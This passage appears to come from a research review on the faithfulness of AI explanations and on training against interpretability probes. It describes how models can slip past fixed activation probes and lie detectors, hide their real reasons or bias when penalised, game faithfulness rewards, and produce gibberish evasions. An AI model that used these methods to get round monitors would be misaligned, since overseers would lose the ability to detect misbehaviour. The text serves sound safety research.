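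Another approach is to train the model so that deletion becomes a fair test. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) does this for RoBERTa, a language model originally trained on texts with only a small share of the words masked. Developers usually fine-tune RoBERTa for a task on complete texts. When the researchers masked every word, a model fine-tuned in this way did worse than guessing the most common class.

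Masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch complete. In each text in the other half, it masks a randomly chosen share of the words, from 0% to 100%. The model must predict the right label either way. Average accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets didn't fall. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and it sometimes failed to converge on two artificial reasoning tasks.

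The researchers also checked whether masked texts were now familiar to the model. They recorded its activations on randomly masked validation texts and tested statistically whether its activations on texts masked according to each explanation came from the same distribution. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The test can provide good evidence that inputs are unfamiliar, but it can't prove that they are familiar.

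They then measured faithfulness by masking the most important words in steps until none were left, recalculating importance after each step. An explanation counts as faithful if accuracy falls faster than it does when words are masked at random, and the score is the area between the two curves. In classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences, the scores were 12.2% for plain gradients, 31.8% for integrated gradients, 51.6% for masking one word at a time and 56.4% for Zhou and Shah's beam search. A method that multiplies gradients by the input scored −3.7%, which is worse than random masking.

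Madsen and colleagues also divided these scores by a theoretical maximum, and beam search scored 187% of it. The maximum is based on the assumption that accuracy can fall no lower than it does on a blank text. But accuracy can fall further if a method masks only the positive words in a positive review, because the negative ones remain and the model confidently gives the wrong answer.

The paper says that masked fine-tuning also makes explanations more faithful, but the evidence for this is weaker. The test isn't valid without masked fine-tuning, so the researchers had no direct comparison and used results from an older method that deletes the words and retrains the model. For gradients, that method gave a relative score of 26.1%, against 40.4% with masked fine-tuning. But retraining can leak the right label through the pattern of deletions, and it tests a different model from the one people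 will use. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to make its tests less sensitive to strange inputs.

Masked fine-tuning avoids the wrapper's problem because its loss doesn't include the faithfulness score. The loss rewards the best guess the model can make from the remaining words, so a model that became needlessly uncertain whenever words were missing would do worse in training. A developer could still deliberately deceive people by adding a wrapper afterwards, and mask tokens would make missing words even easier for its detector to find.

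In their survey of new approaches, Madsen and colleagues distinguish making a model measurable from training it until a given explanation becomes faithful. The second approach works only if the score in the loss approximates faithfulness well enough, and Jethani and colleagues had already shown how a selector can exploit a score that doesn't. Making a model measurable rests on a weaker assumption, that the model handles masked texts sensibly, which developers can test before looking at any explanation. They can then search for the best explanation without changing the weights.

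Researchers at Guide Labs include this condition in their definition of faithfulness in their work on Steerling-8B. An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions, within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind the model encountered in training. Masking qualifies for Steerling, which learned to write by filling in masked tokens. Most chatbots write from left to right and are not trained on masked tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest adding mask tokens to the training of these models but leave that for later work.

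### Changing the input without breaking it

If a model can't handle missing words, researchers can change the facts in the input instead. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks language models to name the three factors from a fixed list that most influenced a decision. It then measures how much each factor matters by making controlled changes to the input. One measure is how often the decision stays the same when only that factor is kept. The models' rankings only partly matched these measurements, and the three factors they named were not reliably the three strongest.

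*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes to correct explanations before anyone reads them. Its system explains the decisions of software agents that play Crafter, a survival game. A language model might write that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system then removes the iron from the game state and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

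The explanations were scored by how often another language model could use them to predict what the agent would do in altered game states. The score was 46% with these checks and 17% without them. Asking the explaining model to reflect on its draft, without running the agent, gave only 18%. Kim and colleagues changed only the explanation, so the agent could not have learned to behave differently during tests. But the system also checks its claims by editing the game state and running the agent, so the final score is less independent than a held-out measure should be.

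## Training language models to give faithful reasons

Language models can also explain themselves in sentences. Some give their reasons after answering, and many write out their reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Sentences can describe influences that highlighted words can't, such as a rule the model applied or a user's opinion it deferred to. They can also be made up, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. Researchers have developed several scores for the faithfulness of written reasons, and some now train models to score higher.

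### Corrupting the reasoning

One way to test faithfulness is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes too. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) gives the example of a model that works out 3! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. A researcher replaces the 6 with an 8 and asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 6, its answer didn't depend on that line.

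Lanham and colleagues, who developed this kind of test in 2023, also tried cutting the model's reasoning short, replacing it with meaningless filler, and rewording its beginning. If a model relies on its reasoning, mistakes, cuts and filler should affect its answer, but rewording should not.

This test is less reliable on easy questions, because a model that can answer correctly without writing anything down may ignore a corrupted chain of thought even if the original text accurately described its calculation. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the reasoning text improved accuracy only slightly in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so the models may have been relying on the question alone.

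A model can also pass the test without giving faithful reasons. Suppose a user asks whether 3! is (A) 3 or (B) 6, and suggests A. The model writes that 3! = 3 and answers A. Its answer may depend entirely on that text, but the text leaves out the user's suggestion, which led the model to write that 3! = 3.

### Checking whether the reasons mention an influence

The word-insertion test can catch such omissions, because it checks whether an explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer.

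*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. The researchers gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a text in which an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and asked whether this meant the man was outdoors. The model answered with 99.8% confidence that the text left the question open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered with 93.8% confidence that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention the word "greyish", which had changed the answer.

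The score, called phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over many such cases. Suppose researchers insert a word into 100 inputs, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| The word didn't change the answer | 10 | 40 |

The score is

(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A perfect explainer would score 1. Repeating the whole input earns no credit, although it gets a perfect score on the simpler insertion test. The paper proves that explanations unrelated to influence can't be expected to score above zero.

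But the score also depends on how often the inserted words change the model's answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. If a model still mentions 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others, its score at that 1.4% rate falls from 0.6 to about 0.17, although its explanations are no worse. Scores from datasets with different rates are therefore hard to compare.

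### Unlearning a step

These tests change what the model reads. In 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed a method that changes the model's weights instead. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use and extend this method in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They split a chain of thought into steps. For each step, they briefly train a copy of the model to make the step's main words less likely, while keeping its behaviour on other texts close to the original. They then ask the copy the question again. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the knowledge in that step. The extended score is the share of steps for which the answer changes.

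Unlearning comes closer to the model's internal process than rewriting its text does, but it tests only the knowledge stated in the chain of thought, so it would miss an unstated bias that determined the answer. It is also unreliable for mathematics and code, because unlearning a number or a plus sign disrupts far more than one step. It takes about 20 minutes per question on one A100 processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for cutting the text short.

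### Predicting what the model will do next

The last kind of score asks whether the reasons are useful for predicting the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a second model a question, the first model's answer, and a related question that differs in one or two details. For example, the related question might describe the same heart patient at a different age. The second model predicts the first model's new answer, once with the explanation and once without it. If its accuracy is *A*₁ with the explanation and *A*₀ without, then

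normalised gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, and the gain is 0.33.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, and found gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge and aren't only sensible guesses about why anyone would give that answer.

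But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests which compare only a model's outputs measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree, so consistency, though necessary for faithfulness, doesn't establish it. When they ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests often disagreed. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two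 patterns. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness.

### FaithMATE: training on one score and testing on the others

If the scores measure different things, training on one may not improve the others and might make them worse. Sun and colleagues built a system called FaithMATE to test this. They used three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic).

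For each training question, a model wrote 40 chains of thought. The researchers scored all 40 with a single measure and kept the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best one (supervised fine-tuning) or to make the best one more likely relative to the worst (direct preference optimisation).

The researchers used six scores. Four came from corrupting the text by cutting it short, adding a mistake, substituting filler or rewording it. The fifth was the unlearning score. The sixth, CC-SHAP, was too slow for training, so they used it only for evaluation. They produced 60 trained models, one for each combination of five training scores, three models, two datasets and two training methods. The score used for training rose in 55 of the 60.

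The table shows how often scores held out of training rose as well. "Text-based" covers every score except unlearning.

| Trained on | Evaluated on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption score | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Text-based scores, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Text-based scores, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| A corruption score | The other corruption scores, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
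| A corruption score | The other corruption scores, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

If training had no effect on a held-out score, it would still rise about half the time by chance. The rates in the first three rows are well above half, and those in the last two are only moderately above it. Training on a corruption score improved the unlearning score more reliably than it improved the other corruption scores, which is surprising because the corruption scores look much more like each other.

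The figure of 23 out of 25 excludes one model, a Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA, because it did so badly. Its unlearning score, which it was trained on, rose by 0.038, but all four corruption scores fell and its accuracy dropped by 4.8 percentage points. With this model included, the count is 24 out of 30. Excluding it makes sense for estimating the typical result, but it is also an example of the failure the experiment was meant to detect.

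### What FaithMATE shows about erosion

In FaithMATE, the trained and held-out scores usually rose together, rather than showing the loss of value that Goodhart's law predicts. A real improvement in faithfulness is therefore a reasonable explanation for much of the gain.

Another possible explanation is that training made the models' answers easier to change. The tests that use cuts, added mistakes, filler or unlearning all give a model a better score when its answer changes, so such a model would do better on all of them without being more faithful. Rewording is the only corruption that should leave the answer unchanged, and its score improved the least reliably of the four corruptions when the researchers trained on a different one. Training on added mistakes made the rewording score worse in all six cases on OpenBookQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to be sensitive to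 its text can damage its ability to ignore harmless changes.

Adding together the weight changes from two trained Llama models had much larger effects. Combining the model trained on cuts with the one trained on filler raised the score for cuts from 0.121 to 0.376 and the score for filler from 0.155 to 0.380. The score for added mistakes, which neither model had trained on, more than doubled. But all six combinations tested did worse on rewording than the original model, which fits the idea that the answers had become fragile. However, training on OpenBookQA made every model more accurate, which would be unexpected if the training mainly made answers unstable.

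Some results look like clear cases of erosion. After Gemma trained by preference on LogiQA, its score for cuts rose by 0.035 and its unlearning score fell by 0.066. The same thing happened when it trained on added mistakes and on filler. Five of the eight failures behind the "40 of 48" came from Gemma on LogiQA. The largest fall was in a Llama model trained on rewording, whose unlearning score lost a third of its value, from 0.220 to 0.147, while the trained score rose slightly. A developer who checked only the trained score would have thought all of these models had improved.

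Most of the effects were small. Averaged over all scores, the gain was 0.020 from preference training and 0.013 from imitation. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for two combinations of model and dataset, and in each, 43 of the 50 intervals excluded zero. But those intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

A score can also rise when the reasoning is wrong. One question asked what would stop a car quicker, with options that included wet and worn brake pads. Before training, Qwen's reasoning supported dry pads, which weren't an option, and it then picked the wet ones. After training, it wrote that water increases friction by acting as a "bonding agent", and picked the wet ones again. Its score for cuts rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning now supports the answer, and the model may have relied on it, but both are wrong.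 This kind of improved agreement between text and answer was the most common pattern among the largest gains.

The most important gap is that all the training was offline. The models wrote their 40 chains of thought before training began, so they could learn only from texts they already tended to produce. Reinforcement learning generates new texts throughout training and rewards those that score best, which gives a model many more chances to find one that exploits the score. This is a concern because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results indicate that mild selection on a flawed measure can help even where strong selection does harm. Sun and colleagues couldn't test reinforcement learning because most of the scores take too long to compute.

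### Rewarding a model for disclosing influences

The mention test is fast enough for reinforcement learning. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly", because the word changed the answer. If the word had made no difference, the explanation would earn the reward by leaving it out.

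The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Some models trained on random words like "secretly", and others on opinions, such as a statement that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

The phi-CCT scores started near zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 on random words and 0.664 on opinions, while Qwen scored 0.404 and 0.607. Half the inputs in each dataset contained an influential insertion, so a score of 0.664 means that whether an insertion was influential matched whether the explanation mentioned it in about 83% of cases, if both kinds of error were equally common. The best score on datasets not used in training was 0.691.

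Cheah and colleagues also tried asking the models directly whether an insertion had changed their answer, and fine-tuning them on the correct yes or no. The models got much better at this question, but still left the influence out of their explanations. Some wrote that the word had not affected the decision. Knowing about an influence and reporting it were apparently separate skills, and only reinforcement learning taught the second. (The paper gives the same two figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both tests on opinions, so one pair may be an error.)

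The researchers looked for several ways in which the models might have gamed the reward:

- Always mentioning the insertion, or never mentioning it, would earn the reward only half the time, because the data were balanced.
- Copying large parts of the prompt would help to guarantee a mention. The share of words copied from the prompt didn't rise noticeably in explanations that correctly mentioned an influence.
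- Writing less would reduce the risk of mentioning something irrelevant. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out.

The shorter explanations are a drawback, since they give an overseer less context. The labels may also be out of date, because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential only before training, and training may have changed the model's decisions. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels.

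New datasets are a fairly weak test, because the models were still scored on the measure used to reward them. Testing on a different kind of influence is more demanding, and the results were poor. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions and Qwen showed no transfer. Neither model showed transfer from opinions to random words. The models may therefore have learned mostly to report particular kinds of insertion. They may also have learned which words tend to change answers in general, which another model could guess equally well. Comparing the models' explanations with ones written by other models, as Mayne and colleagues did, would help distinguish this from self-knowledge.

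Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, for disclosing what influenced their answers. They add cues to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by one of the options. A second model reads the chain of thought and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say whether the cue influenced it, up to 10 times, until the prediction is right. It then trains on the successful texts and learns to avoid the misleading ones. Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

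The training improved detection of cues by 35 points, on a measure that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. The gain was only 2 points for related questions without cues. The improvement didn't carry over to cues that argued against an option instead of for it. As with Cheah and colleagues' models, the improvement was greatest for the kind of influence used in training.

### Training on constructed explanations

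Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, constructed explanations for models to imitate. They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one whose masking most reduced the model's confidence. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". They then trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to explain their labels by naming that word, writing out the text with it masked, or replacing it so that the text would get a different label.

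An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's prediction. Training raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. These are the results for the larger model on the sentiment of social media posts:

| Style | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Masking the word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
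| Replacing the word | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the models on the correct labels for the posts, without explanations, didn't produce similar gains.

The low percentages are partly due to the test. Even the constructed explanations passed only about a third of the time when the edit masked a word, probably because the remaining words often support the same prediction, as with the film reviews.

The test also resembles the training, since both depend on what happens when a word is masked. Better evidence comes from testing a style of explanation the model wasn't trained on. On the sentiment task, a model trained only to name influential words also got better at replacing them, which involves writing a new sentence. Naming words also improved on tasks that weren't in the training data, by 7.2 points on one and 4.4 on another, while the other two styles mostly didn't transfer.

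Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had learned to name words from a fixed list. A model trained on sentiment named words like "hate" and "sad" for posts, but "Iraq" and "Google" when it had to classify news by topic. The model therefore wasn't using one fixed list, but it could still have been naming whichever word was most typical of the label. Hsia and colleagues used that method to get good scores for explanations that ignored a model's workings.

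### Rewarding disclosure and penalising unwanted reasoning

All this training rewards a model for reporting influences accurately. Hase and Potts want their models' reasoning to show when the models defer to professors, but they don't try to stop them from deferring.

Overseers also read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a developer who finds some might be tempted to penalise the offending text. This is a very different incentive. Suppose a model sometimes follows a leaked answer key:

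| What happened | Reward for accurate disclosure | Penalty for mentioning the key |
|---|---|---|
| Used the key and said so | 1 | −1 |
| Used the key and didn't say so | 0 | 0 |
| Didn't use the key but said it did | 0 | −1 |
| Didn't use the key or mention it | 1 | 0 |

The disclosure reward encourages a model that uses the key to admit it, whereas the penalty encourages silence about the key whether or not the model used it. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage cheating. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that this kind of pressure can lead a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can also make reasoning text more informative.

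### Faithful except where it matters

Developers may combine a disclosure reward with training that favours answers people like. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* warns that a model could then learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

An average score would barely fall if a model hid only the cases that an overseer most needs to find. Suppose an influence changes the model's answer in 100 of 200 cases. The model reports it in 96 of them and conceals it in the other four, where the true reason was, say, an applicant's race. If the model never reports an influence that wasn't there, its phi-CCT is still 0.96.

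Mayne and colleagues looked for this pattern in models without special training for faithfulness, and mostly didn't find it. When predicting people's incomes, the models were more likely to give badly misleading explanations if the people in the two questions differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The models seemed to have trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and showed little sign of covering up prejudice. In moral dilemmas, differences in social values raised the risk of badly misleading explanations by about 10%.

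The training experiments are also mildly encouraging. Models' explanations rarely mention that an answer follows a user's opinion. Cheah and colleagues trained models to mention this much more often, as did Hase and Potts. But neither team also rewarded the models for giving reasons that people would approve of, so the training didn't reward hiding the user's influence.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* suggests studying tasks in which a model can get the best results only by using information it has been told to ignore. For a model trained for disclosure on ordinary tasks, one of these would be a much harder test than any held-out dataset used so far.

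## Training a model on readings of its own activations

Developers can also use a probe to read a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. Some have begun to use these readings in training. As with written reasons, the risk is that the model may learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour.

### What a probe measures

The simplest probe is linear. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the probe's score is

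*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *w* holds one weight for each activation and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the probe has detected the property, such as dishonesty. To fit a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, record the activations, and adjust *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception, they do this by minimising the average of ln(1 + *e*⁻ʸᶻ), where *y* is 1 for a falsehood and −1 for anything else. A falsehood that scores 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum, and one that scores −2 adds about 2.13. The language model's own weights stay as they are.

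Researchers usually measure how well a probe works by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

A probe detects a property without explaining a decision. For example, a toxicity probe may show that a model's activations differ between toxic and polite text, but it can't show why the model wrote a toxic reply. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) adds the usual caution that even a very accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

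A probe may also detect little more than particular words. Tsatsos (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using safe prompts with alarming words deliberately included. The probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but the size of their advantage depended on the test set.

Experiments with probes are therefore evidence about faithfulness only by analogy. A probe score and an explanation are both readings of a model, and training on either may make that reading unreliable. An advantage of probes is that researchers can fit a new one after training to check whether the property can still be read from the activations.

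### Penalties and preferences

A probe score can go straight into the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on toxic internet comments with

*L* = language loss + *λ* × *p*(*h*)

where *p*(*h*) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training gets exact information about which changes to the activations would lower the score. After ordinary training on these comments, 38% of the model's replies were toxic. With the penalty the figure was 35%, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts.

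In another, less direct use of probes, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and preference training favoured the reply with the lowest probe score over the one with the highest. No gradient passed through the probe, so the model learned only from finished texts. For comparison, one version used an ordinary text classifier to choose the replies. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

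| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUC, probes held out of training | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity was hardest to read from the activations of the model trained without a probe. This is some evidence against the idea that developers can keep their probes reliable by training only on outputs. But Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy. They also couldn't tell whether probe-based training had removed toxic reasoning or only the toxic words.

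In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the training setup. Their detector mostly tracked whether a statement was true, but it relied partly on accidental cues, which they could exploit with a reply written by hand.

### Fixed and refitted probes

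*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), published in September, examines whether it helps to keep updating the probe. Probes were the only source of information about what counted as good behaviour. At each step the model wrote replies, the probes scored every token in them, and training reduced

*L* = *L*ₚᵣₒ♭ₑ + *β* × *L*ₖₗ

For a single probe, the first term is the average over all tokens of

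max(0, 1 + *z*)

so a token that scores 2 adds 3, and a token that scores −1 or less adds nothing. With several probes, the loss adds up this quantity for each of them. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model and the trained one on ordinary, harmless requests. It discourages training from damaging the model's other abilities.

In the fixed version, the researchers fitted the probes once and did not update them. In the refitted version, they ran the current model on the original labelled texts after every step and updated the probes to match its new activations.

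The difference matters because a model can lower its loss on a fixed probe without changing what it writes. Suppose harmful replies score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. If training shifts the activations so that every score drops by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The average harmful reply then adds nothing to the loss, but harmful and harmless replies are as far apart as before, and later layers can compensate for the shift. Refitting the probe would move its boundary with the activations, so harmful replies would again score 2 on average and the loss would return to 3.

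The test used two models that would comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which had little or no safety training, and a copy of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Another language model rated how useful the replies would be to someone with bad intentions, from 0 to 1. This rating was a held-out measure because it was based on the text of the replies and was not part of the training loss.

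With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the harmfulness rating stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The activations of harmful and harmless replies had moved together across the boundary, much as in the example. With refitted probes, harmfulness fell substantially. For each run, the researchers then picked the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

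Refitting the probes to keep up with the model turned their direction by up to about 90 degrees. By comparison, Tsatsos found that distillation and ordinary instruction training turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by only 17 to 35 degrees. Probes fitted before that training still worked afterwards, with AUC on the main test set changing by between −0.011 and +0.027. So an overseer can probably reuse a probe after ordinary training, but shouldn't count on it after training that optimizes against that probe.

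### Better scores, odd replies

The selected models were less harmful, but at most 1% of their replies to harmful requests were open refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama defined a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, it wrote that it would provide one, then only counted upwards from 1. Broken text like this made up a large share of the replies, especially Mistral's.

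The loss does not specify a good reply. Gibberish scores as low on a harmfulness probe as a polite refusal does, and the Kullback–Leibler term protects only replies to harmless requests. So the fall in harmfulness is real, but part of it comes from the model producing useless replies.

The honesty experiment had cleaner results. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against refitted dishonesty probes. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. When told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented a whistleblower, while the trained one objected that the animal was real.

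| Qwen3-14B | MASK honesty |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.47 |
| Trained against one linear probe | 0.63 |
| Trained against several non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Trained against several linear probes | 0.75 |

The replies stayed coherent, and the model did about as well as before on the general tests. The same 100 prompts were used to pick the best version of each model and to measure the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. The sample is also too small to say much about which kind of probe is best.

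Training against probes also compared well with preference training on the same pairs of harmful and harmless replies. With few pairs, it made Mistral less harmful than preference training did at the same level of general ability, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by 5,000 pairs.

### Fitting a fresh probe

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on 250 unused examples of each class. The table gives the AUC for harmfulness at the best layer.

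| Trained against | Harmfulness of replies | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One fixed linear probe | Stayed high | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One refitted linear probe | Fell | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 fixed non-linear probes | Stayed high | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 refitted non-linear probes | Fell | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For honesty, the fresh probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model.

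These figures are encouraging for both kinds of training. Even where the model had evaded a fixed probe, a newly fitted one would have recovered the property. But a new probe works equally well on the models that improved and on those that didn't. A high AUC after training is therefore no evidence that the training worked, and developers still have to test behaviour separately.

Together, the two tests make some kinds of evasion less likely. If a model trained against refitted probes had stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless text in any way a linear probe can read, the fresh probes would have failed. If the model had learned to represent its own harmful replies differently from the harmful texts used to fit the probes, its replies would have stayed harmful. On the prompts tested, the easiest way to reduce the loss was apparently to write something other than harmful replies.

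That conclusion is limited because the texts in the main fresh-probe test came from existing datasets. The result shows that the model still distinguishes honest from dishonest text in someone else's examples, but not that a probe would detect the model's own lies. On MASK, where the improvement in honesty was measured, a probe fitted to the other dataset had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The largest drop for harmfulness was on the prompts used in training, from 0.97 to 0.91 for Mistral with non-linear probes.

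A newly trained linear probe is also similar to the probes used in training, so it isn't a very independent held-out measure. The researchers didn't check whether other tools for reading activations still worked. For example, an activation oracle might have become less accurate even if linear probes had not.

The training was brief, too. It ran for 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, with 16 prompts per step, so each model trained on at most 800 of its own replies. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. More training would give a model more chances to find a way around the probes, and a more capable model might need fewer chances. The paper leaves open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

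### The most forbidden technique

The best-known case against this kind of training is Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes its central argument. Mowshowitz argues that overseers use interpretability techniques to detect misbehavior, and that training on the results teaches the model to defeat those techniques, so overseers lose the ability to detect misbehavior when they need it most. He concludes that developers should train only on a model's final outputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

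The argument's two main premises are that a model under this pressure will learn to evade the technique and that overseers will have nothing adequate to replace it. The September experiment is a small test of both. Fixed probes quickly failed, as Mowshowitz would predict, but oversight was still possible. For harmfulness, 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies were enough to fit a new probe that worked about as well as one fitted to the original model.

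The experiment can't show whether the same would hold for a model that was hiding something. Overseers can fit a new probe only for a property they already suspect and can label. If a model deceived people only in rare situations, there might be no examples to fit the probe on.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sides with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in February 2026 that the possible benefits and risks both justify more research. The case for that research is that all training rewards a stand-in for what developers want, including training on outputs, and only experiments can show whether activations are a more fragile stand-in. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. The case assumes that developers won't rush to use the methods on their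 most capable models before anyone knows whether activations are more fragile.

Even people who favour the research have worried that refitting a probe during training might push a model towards having no representation that any probe can read. With a fixed probe, they expected that developers could probably fit another after training. The experiment tested both ideas fairly directly. New probes did work after training against fixed ones, and refitting mostly didn't make the models unreadable. The one sign of the feared effect was that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers discarded the probes and fitted new ones from scratch after every step.

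### Keeping the reading out of training's reach

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, calling the straightforward version "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless interpretability becomes much more robust. He defends a different design, which he thinks the human brain uses. People can feel bad when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must be reading their beliefs and turning them into a reward. On Byrnes's account, that reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change what they believe, so it can't train them to form beliefs that the reading would miss.

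Byrnes's proposal depends on keeping beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn separately. Language models have no such division, so the September experiment doesn't test the proposal. The experiment's gradient went directly into the activations that the probes were reading. Byrnes also concedes that if a system happens to try a form of deception that the reading misses, the reward will still encourage it to try that form again.

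Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, had a similar aim when they used probes to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. One pair of probes finds claims in the model's text that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and another pair of probes grades the result. During training, the grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so the model being trained can't raise its grades by shifting its own activations.

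The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from the model being more careful after corrections were inserted into its text, 13 from the corrections themselves, and only 10 from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer. The grading probes worked just as well on its activations as on the frozen copy's.

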